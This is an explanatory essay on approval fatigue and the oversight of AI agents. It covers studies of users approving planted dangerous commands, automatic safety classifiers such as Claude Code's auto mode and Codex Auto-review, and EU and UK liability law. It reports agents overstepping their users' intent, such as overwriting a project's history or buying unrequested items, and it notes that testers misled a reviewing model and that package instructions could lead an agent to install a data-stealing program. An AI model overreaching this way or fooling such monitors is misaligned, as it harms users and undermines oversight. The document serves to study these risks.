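Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests. Nearly all of them are harmless, so approving one usually lets the work continue safely, while refusing one causes a delay. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous, a user who immediately approves everything is right 499 times out of 500. Reading each prompt for 10 seconds would take 83 minutes for each chance to stop a dangerous action.

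Many users eventually get rid of the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 62% of the coding agent's users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

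### Earlier warnings in browsers and phones

Security researchers studied the same problem before AI agents existed. In 2012, when Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Of the survey respondents, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Android switched in 2015 to asking for sensitive permissions when an app first needs them.

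Browser warnings worked better, at least when they were rare and serious. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox and found that users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. Users clicked through more of the certificate warnings, a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. These warnings often appear because the owner of a harmless website has made an administrative mistake. One possible reason for the difference between the browsers is that Firefox could save an exception for a site, while Chrome at the time showed the warning again on each visit.

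Browsers and phones have changed a lot since then, so these figures describe only past behavior. Most users turned back when a browser warned them of malware, which suggests that people don't ignore every warning. But an approval prompt for a shell command is more like the certificate warning, because it appears often and usually when nothing is wrong.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published its experiment on 7 August 2026, when it announced that Claude Code would stop asking most users to approve each action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

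Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic then ran auto mode, the automatic check it was about to make the default, on the same commands and compared the results with the testers' decisions.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

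| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the person and the check to allow a command before it runs would have stopped 937 + 6 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the person raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points over the check alone, and the person still has to answer every prompt. The other 110 commands would have got past both.

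The testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some of the commands were probably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous. A second overseer is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, which these testers rarely did.

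The testers also got worse over a session, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, so part of the decline may reflect which testers remained rather than how tired they were. Even the early rate is very low, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. Some testers may never have read the prompts, or may not have understood the command.

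### How the automatic check works

Auto mode passes the decision to a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something it should block. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read. These can contain a prompt injection, a hidden instruction an attacker planted to take control of the agent. A separate check scans them and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

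File reads don't go through the model because they change nothing, and edits to files inside the project don't because the user can usually reverse them. For every other action, a quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged.

| Test of the version that Anthropic described | First stage alone | Both stages |
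|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate matters most for ordinary use, because those 52 actions came from agents that overstepped while trying to help. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users should be best placed to catch this sort of error, because only they know what they meant.

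A check also has to let harmless actions through. Anyone can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything, and Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused. For example, if 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous, a check that catches 89% of them and blocks 0.4% of the rest will stop about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about four in five of the actions it blocks will be harmless.

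False alarms do little harm if the agent can try something else, as it normally can in auto mode. They would do far more harm if a person had to decide on each one, because that person would soon learn that most alarms are false. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may not have seen a prompt for hours, which is the position of Bainbridge's plant operator, who gets control back only when something has gone wrong.

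OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can't do much damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model allowed 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those 7, so the user had to answer 3 questions instead of 720.

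Auto-review correctly refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached. This is close to auto mode's 89%, though the two were tested on different material. Trębacz and colleagues did not test people on the same cases. They warn that testers misled the reviewing model into approving commands, and that it can't be relied on to stop an AI system that deliberately hides its intentions.

### Does the result hold outside the experiment?

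Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. It published the results in a product announcement and did not include the commands. These are reasons to want an independent replication, but the gap is 75 percentage points, so only a large error would change the conclusion.

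The setting could have made the testers look worse than ordinary users. They had no files of their own to lose, and someone working on their own project would know which folders matter. But the testers were professionals and knew they were being assessed, which usually makes people more careful. A consumer with no programming experience would have more reason to hesitate over a shell command but less chance of understanding it. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

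Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the difference. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each step by hand when a session involves live systems.

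Another test provides little evidence of how well auto mode stops prompt injections, because the Claude models tested resisted nearly all of them without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, made 720 attempts to hijack the models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with every permission check switched off, the success rate against the same models still averaged only 0.09%.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement). But he pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. One of his worries was that a software package's instructions could tell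 the agent to download an innocent-looking helper program that steals the user's data. He could not see how any version of auto mode would prevent this, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Anthropic claims only that auto mode is better than users clicking through prompts. It says switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But few people seem to review carefully for long.

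### What refusal rates leave out

Users of Claude Code refuse only 3% of approval prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but a low refusal rate doesn't prove it:

refusal rate = d × c + (1 − d) × f

A user's refusal rate depends on the share of prompts that are dangerous, the share of those the user catches, and the share of harmless requests the user refuses anyway, so it doesn't show by itself how well the user catches dangerous prompts. If 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a careful user might refuse all 10, plus 20 harmless ones because they would rather do things another way. A careless user might approve all 10 and refuse 30 harmless ones. Both refuse 3% of prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect overseer might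 refuse just 0.1%.

The 39% figure for plans has the same weakness. People can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the method, wanting something added or changing their minds. The figure does show that users are willing to say no when asked a single question in ordinary language about something they care about. They might still miss one harmful step in an otherwise sensible plan. People checking agents' finished work often accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable.

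*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against reading repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. Users may approve requests out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. Researchers can measure vigilance only if they know which requests were dangerous, so Anthropic's planted commands are better evidence of it than its millions of ordinary prompts.

Developers' own accounts suggest that many approvals are careless. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was most common for letting the agent use the internet or connected tools (36%) and least common for letting it read passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

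Developers who reviewed code carefully were only slightly less likely to approve actions without a close look. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the others. Reviewing code doesn't make up for careless approvals, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code it delivers.

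Knowing about the risks did not help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably does not make people careless, but the result gives little reason to expect that a warning campaign would lead to closer review. Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code also reviewed several risky kinds of action more closely. They may simply be more careful people, or having something concrete to look at may help.

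### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People can also oversee an agent by watching it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published before auto mode became the default, describes how Claude Code users shift from approving actions to monitoring the agent this way. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of the agent's turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

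Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would annoy them without necessarily making anyone safer.

The data fit that reading but also fit others. Not every interruption catches an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but they also did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) or because they had already got enough help (7%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. And an agent that doesn't stop for approval may work longer in each turn, giving users more time to interrupt it. At Anthropic, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's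 success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

This evidence does not show that consumers would develop the same habits. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it. A person whose agent is negotiating a refund by email cannot run such a test. Watching also works only while the user is still at the screen, and the drivers and safety operators in earlier experiments and crashes did not keep watching for long.

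### People outside the software industry

The closest test of ordinary consumers is small. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

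Users in one group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users in a third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

| | Approve every action | AI model refers some actions | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
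| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

These people blocked a far larger share than the professional testers' 13.6%, but the two results are hardly comparable. More than a third of the requests in Yan's simulation went too far, so refusing was often right. The prompts described each action in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes. The researcher also decided which requests went too far. Among people asked to approve or refuse each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

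In the second group, the AI model flagged every overreaching action and people saw fewer prompts, but they still approved 46% of those actions, no better than the group with 18 prompts. Cutting the number of prompts may help over a long day of work, but it did not make people more discerning in a short session. Unlike a check that blocks overreaching actions itself, one that leaves the decision to the user can let through about half of those it catches.

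Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, so most of the rules led to approval prompts again. When prompted, participants approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. They may have felt that the rule had already dealt with the risk. Some members of this group joined later and were not randomly assigned, so its lower score is less certain than the other two.

### What Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini ask before acting

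In late October 2026, Anthropic began extending auto mode from Claude Code to new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Its published data on auto mode cover only Claude Code. Mistakes in a coding project are often reversible, while a consumer's agent may send messages and spend money. Engineers at two of the companies that Vorwerck describes, Nuro and Garner Health, use auto mode for most of their work but make exceptions for communicating with other people. Such messages will be a large part of what many consumers' agents do. Consumers can still choose a different mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists three for its browser agent: the user approves each action, an automatic check reviews each action, or nobody reviews them.

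OpenAI also sorts actions by risk. ChatGPT, which can work in a user's email, files and other connected apps, automatically approves low-risk actions unless another setting applies, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. It may ask for confirmation before sending a message, deleting a file, changing security settings or buying something, and it may refuse some requests outright. Users can make it ask about everything, or only about changes. Some can also click "Always allow", but OpenAI doesn't offer this for actions that need extra safety review. That limit makes sense, because a tired user could otherwise turn off the most important prompts.

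For work on the user's own computer, ChatGPT's desktop app still requires manual approval by default whenever the agent wants to use the internet or leave its workspace. OpenAI's developer documentation says that users must enable automatic review in the settings before they can select it. The two companies have built similar checks but chosen opposite defaults. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier product with a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on some websites. This was closer to partial automation in a car than to a take-over request. The product's successor, ChatGPT Work, arrived in July 2026. Users can follow its progress and approve important actions, according to OpenAI's release notes for ChatGPT Business.

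Google relies more openly on the user. Gemini Spark, its agent for longer tasks, should ask for confirmation before it sends messages, changes the user's data, makes purchases or submits web forms. It may also hand over the browser so that the user can type a password or payment details. For browsing tasks, the user first gets a plan to review, and Google asks them to check that Gemini has understood the request and their personal information (*Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*). Given how often people reject plans in Claude Code, users may pay more attention to a plan than to a string of small requests, but Google has not published how many mistakes they catch by reviewing one.

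Having the user type the payment details is a stronger safeguard than a confirmation button. The user keeps doing part of the task, like the Chalmers drivers who kept steering and never expected the car to steer for them. A user who has to enter the card number will at least look at the payment page, although they may still overlook a wrong date or quantity.

Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* says that active supervision by the user is the most important protection and that Google's safeguards are not meant to replace it. Yet Spark can run up to 15 tasks at once and carry out scheduled tasks while the user is away. Google warns that an offline user may be unable to stop an unintended action, and it advises against scheduling anything sensitive.

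## Who is responsible when the user is the safeguard?

Like Google with Gemini Spark, European law relies on human supervision for some AI systems. It requires businesses that use these systems to provide a trained overseer, but it doesn't require anyone to provide one for private users. British law on self-driving cars, by contrast, generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives if the car doesn't need them to watch the road.

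### Trained overseers in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and AI for uses listed in the Act, such as recruiting staff or deciding who can borrow money. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

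*Article 14*, in the European Commission's published text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to do this must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors the overseer should catch.

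*Article 26*, also published by the European Commission, requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties resemble those of a safety driver's employer.

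A private user gets none of this, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". Another clause exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus but left both provisions unchanged, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

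Exempting private users from these duties makes sense, because someone planning a holiday should not have to appoint a trained supervisor and keep six months of logs. But the Act does not transfer the deployer's duty to anyone else, so the consumer becomes the overseer by default.

### A bank employee and a customer with the same agent

Suppose a bank employee uses an AI agent to score loan applicants, and a customer uses the same agent to fill in a loan application. *Essential Services*, a list of examples from the European Commission, says that scoring a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use but helping an applicant complete the form is not, even if the AI system also tells them how their answers might affect the chance of approval.

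| | Employee scores loan applicants | Employee plans a meeting | Customer fills in a loan application |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk use? | Yes | No | No |
| Who must assign a trained overseer? | The bank, from December 2027 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who must support the user's AI literacy? | The bank | The bank | Nobody |

Whether a use is high-risk depends on its purpose, and working for a company does not make it so, as the middle column shows. Most errands that consumers give to agents are not on the list of high-risk uses. Even if a private customer's use were high-risk, the customer would have no assigned overseer, because there would be no deployer to appoint one.

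If the agent enters an income of €25,000 instead of €52,000, the bank's overseer should have the training and authority to correct the mistake, but the customer has to notice it unaided. That may be easy, since people generally know their own income, but the customer might not notice that the agent has chosen an unsuitable type of loan.

The bank already has a duty to support AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, but the Digital Omnibus weakened it. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires them to take measures to support literacy but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on the company's behalf, but not customers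 using a product for themselves.

The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category and face these duties only if they count as high-risk. Other parts of the Act already protect consumers, including its bans on harmful manipulation and its transparency rules. Consumer protection and product safety laws also still apply.

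### Can a provider avoid the high-risk category?

A company that sells one agent for almost every purpose may struggle to keep it out of the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk uses count as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, and even the final version will not be binding.

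On this reading, the provider of the agent in the bank example might have to design it for effective oversight, which could also help the customer. Article 14 lets providers build safeguards into the system, leave some for the deployer to put in place, or both. A private user has no duty to put safeguards in place, so only the built-in ones would be dependable. If the provider had clearly ruled out credit scoring and the bank used the agent for it anyway, the bank could take on the provider's legal obligations.

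Adding an approval prompt would not take the system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission says in the same draft that human involvement does not change what a system is for, and that a provider can't exempt a system by requiring a person to take part. This is sensible given how few dangerous commands the professional testers refused. If a prompt exempted a system, companies would have a reason to add prompts whether or not anyone read them. The draft also treats linked agents as one system, so companies can't escape the rules by splitting a high-risk job between them.

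### When responsibility moves from the driver

The AI Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law, which has had to define what counts as a driver when the car drives itself. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment, published as a proposal by UNECE (2020) and in force since 2022, allows an automated system to meet this requirement while it is driving if it complies with national rules. National law determines who faces prosecution or pays compensation.

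The UN's road-safety forum has also adopted a resolution on what people may do while the car drives. The resolution covers take-over requests, checks that the driver is available, and driver education and testing, according to *United Nations Automated Vehicles group adopts new road traffic rules*, a notice from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers. The FIA argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

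The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts much of that principle into law. A car can count as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it so they can intervene immediately. A Level 2 car can't pass this test, so the person supervising it is still legally the driver, even if the first alert comes as late as it did in the Xiaomi crash.

In a car that passes the self-driving test, the person in the driving seat may be a "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position to take control but isn't doing so. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects this person from prosecution for the way the car drives, with limits that depend on the stage of the handover.

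| Situation | Can the person be prosecuted for how the car drives? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself and has not asked for help | No |
| The car has issued a take-over request and the time allowed is still running | No |
| The time has run out and the person has not taken over | Yes, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the lack of response |
| The person has taken over, but the offence results from something the car did earlier | No, if they have driven as a careful and competent driver would |
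| The person deliberately tampered with the car to use the feature where it is not authorised | Yes |

In DEKRA's experiment, a car drifted into the oncoming lane without warning. Under this protection, the user-in-charge of an authorised car on a British road would not have committed an offence through the drift itself. The rule in the fourth row stops blame from passing to the user when a car hands over control in the last second before a crash.

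The Act also requires the government to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that anyone who might legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive a take-over request and has enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and handle the situation safely if nobody responds. The Act doesn't specify a minimum time, but the UN's 10-second minimum for Level 3 cars is one possible benchmark.

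The user-in-charge is still responsible for their own condition and qualifications, such as being sober and having a licence, and for paying tolls. Someone who sleeps through a request to take over could also be prosecuted if the car stops as designed but blocks the road. In court, the person has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time allowed had not run out. They might need the car's records to do so, and the government can require the company to collect and share such data.

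The company has general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal, but it is not automatically prosecuted in the driver's place. The government can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, including after a traffic offence. A separate 2018 law covers compensation. The insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault.

Most of this is untested in practice. The sections on the user-in-charge were not in force when Parliament passed the Act, and the government aimed to introduce the full scheme in the second half of 2027. The Act needs many further regulations to settle liability in detail, according to *Automated Vehicles Act*, a guide by the law firm Shoosmiths.

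The British rule links the user's protection to the car's design, so a company can't call its car self-driving while relying on the owner to watch the road. AI agents have no equivalent scheme, so a company can advertise an agent that works while the customer is away and still tell the customer to supervise it.

### What the providers' terms ask of users

In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told people to evaluate output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate", before using or sharing it. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic told users not to rely on outputs or its agents' actions without independently confirming their accuracy. Google makes a similar demand of Gemini Spark's users.

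Users can check a draft letter before they use it, but checking is too late when an agent has already sent an email or paid a bill. No one can independently confirm an action if the product does not show what the agent did.

The terms also do little to influence behaviour. Reading the manual barely helped drivers in the simulator, and few consumers will read an agent's terms that carefully before asking it to book a table.

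A company can still point to these clauses when a customer complains after something goes wrong. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American users also limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. European consumer law restricts such limits, and product liability law restricts them further.

### Product liability and the distracted user

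The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless, and it expressly includes software. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect.

When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its rules, this includes some misuse, such as a machine's user losing concentration. Under the recitals, warnings alone also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer whose design depends on the user's constant attention will therefore find it harder to argue that an inattentive customer misused the product. The manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to a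 person injured by a defective product.

However, the directive compensates people only for injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. If an agent permanently deletes someone's family photographs, the loss could qualify. If it books a non-refundable flight for the wrong week, the customer has lost only money, which the directive does not cover. A programmer whose agent deletes a client's database would also have to rely on other laws, because the data were used professionally.

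The injured person generally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect or a causal link if proof would be excessively difficult. But one mistake doesn't necessarily make an agent defective, and it is still unclear how reliable the public is entitled to expect an agent to be.

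Courts can also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. A company could argue that the customer was at fault for clicking "approve". How much that click should count depends on what the prompt showed and whether an ordinary person could have understood it.

### The moral crumple zone

Taking such a click at face value risks creating what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame often falls on a person who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

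One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious errors and stalled the aircraft. Without denying these errors, Elish objects to accounts that concentrate on the pilots and pay too little attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice and then left them to deal with a confusing emergency. Elish's argument extends Bainbridge's point that automation leaves the hardest part of the job to a person, by adding that this person may also be blamed for failing at it.

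After the Tempe crash, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Her case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have watched the road and probably prevented the death. But Uber had also supervised her poorly, so the criminal case dealt with only part of what went wrong.

Approval prompts could easily put consumers in the same position. If the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had been real, each approval would have left a record of a person agreeing to something harmful, but not of whether the prompt had made the danger clear. Someone who approves a command without seeing what it will do has formal authority over the action but very little control.

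The term can also become an excuse. To decide whether it applies, a court or investigator could ask whether an ordinary user, with the information and time available, could have noticed the error and stopped it. An ordinary user could have spotted the missing item in the pizza order, but probably not the access-control flaw in the apps that Lovable built.

### What users can fairly answer for

Providers can reasonably reply that users choose the task, decide which accounts the agent can reach and may switch off its safety checks. Users also know things the provider can't, such as which of two cousins called Maria should get the invitation. If companies had to pay for every misunderstanding of what a user wanted, they might stop offering capable agents, and users would have less reason to give clear instructions.

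Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In an invented example, an agent takes 100 million actions a year for its users, and one in 10,000 causes a loss, averaging $50, for a total of $500,000. If users spent 5 seconds checking each action, they would spend about 139,000 hours a year, worth nearly $2.8 million at $20 an hour. If the provider could prevent 90% of the losses with a $300,000 safeguard, it would save users $450,000.

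The provider should pay for the safeguard in this example. But if its terms make users bear every loss, it gains nothing by paying, except perhaps a better reputation. Each user loses half a cent per action on average, so few will check or complain. In the example of the two Marias, the user should take the precaution, because they can prevent the mistake by typing a surname, while the provider would have to interrupt millions of people to ask which person they meant.

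Under this approach, users would be responsible for the instructions they give, the facts only they know and the risks they knowingly accept. Providers would be responsible for hidden faults, prompts that people can't understand and lapses of attention that the provider could have predicted. A user who switches off the safety checks has accepted some risk, but how much depends on why they did it. They have a weak case against the provider if they wanted an agent to act freely on a company's live systems, and a better one if they had already seen fifty harmless prompts that afternoon.

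## How should oversight be designed and tested for untrained users?

A product for untrained users should stay reasonably safe when the user does nothing, because training prevents inattention less than it prevents other failures. Driver monitoring and clearer decisions can reduce the remaining risk. A manufacturer has to test the combination on people like its customers to find out how well it works, and medical regulators already have methods for such tests.

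### When nobody responds

A car can stop if its driver doesn't respond, and an agent can treat a user's silence as a refusal. But an agent with standing permission to act never asks the user, so it needs limits that don't depend on a response.

| Design | What it no longer assumes | Main cost | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops if nobody takes over | The driver is awake and responds in time | A stationary car may block a live lane | Errors the car does not recognise |
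| The agent takes only reversible actions | The user notices an error before it happens | Many useful actions cannot be undone | Errors nobody finds while the old version still exists |
| Spending limits | The user checks every payment | The agent cannot make a large purchase the user wants | Wrong purchases below the limit |
| Restricted access | The user recognises a dangerous command | The agent can do less | Mistakes within the access it has |
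| Delayed execution | The user decides on the spot | Everything happens later | Errors nobody looks for during the delay |

Witt, Raisch and colleagues, in *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, describe a BMW test car that warned drivers who had looked away for 3 to 5 seconds, told them to take over 4 seconds later, and began to stop after another 4 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels roughly 350 to 400 metres between the driver looking away and the car beginning to stop. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, note that such a slowdown happens in live traffic, so some cars also make an emergency call.

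Stopping in a live lane is better than carrying on with a sleeping driver, but it can still be deadly. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which Fords using Level 2 automation hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. A car that stops in its lane depends on the next driver noticing it, and that driver may also be relying on automation.

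Exact undo is hard to provide for agents. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for it: someone must have saved the full earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An edit to a private file can meet all three conditions, but a sent email can't, because deleting it doesn't make the recipient forget it.

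Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use by how far their effects can be undone. Of the 203 that do more than read information, 115 fell into the least recoverable class. These labels are drafts produced with AI assistance, and they may overstate how easily effects can be undone. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 tools, again with AI assistance, he rated 67 as harder to undo than in the draft and only 6 as easier. An agent limited to reversible actions would therefore be unable to do much of what people want from it.

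Undoing an agent's changes can also cause damage. If a colleague edits a file after the agent does, restoring the old copy erases the colleague's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, merging the versions preserved both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but a person still had to resolve overlapping edits.

Sorting actions by reversibility didn't reduce the number of approval prompts either. In a replay of 1,209 harmless recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi's system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. The number would fall if developers made more of their tools' actions reversible, but only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) offered any way to roll back an agent's changes, and fewer still could undo outside effects such as payments.

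Spending limits cap losses that the user may not be able to recover. A limit on each payment is not enough. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents, points out that a series of valid payments can add up to more than the user intended. With a limit of $50 per purchase, an agent could make twenty purchases of $45 and spend $900. A total budget of $200 would stop it after the fourth. The Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by AI agents, already supports total budgets and a maximum number of payments, according to *ActWithin* (2026).

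Limits still depend on somebody setting them correctly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical buyer who mistakenly authorises an agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000. The buyer corrects the limit during negotiations, but the agent checked it only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The paper proposes a final confirmation and a cooling-off period. A low default limit would also help consumers, who may never open the settings.

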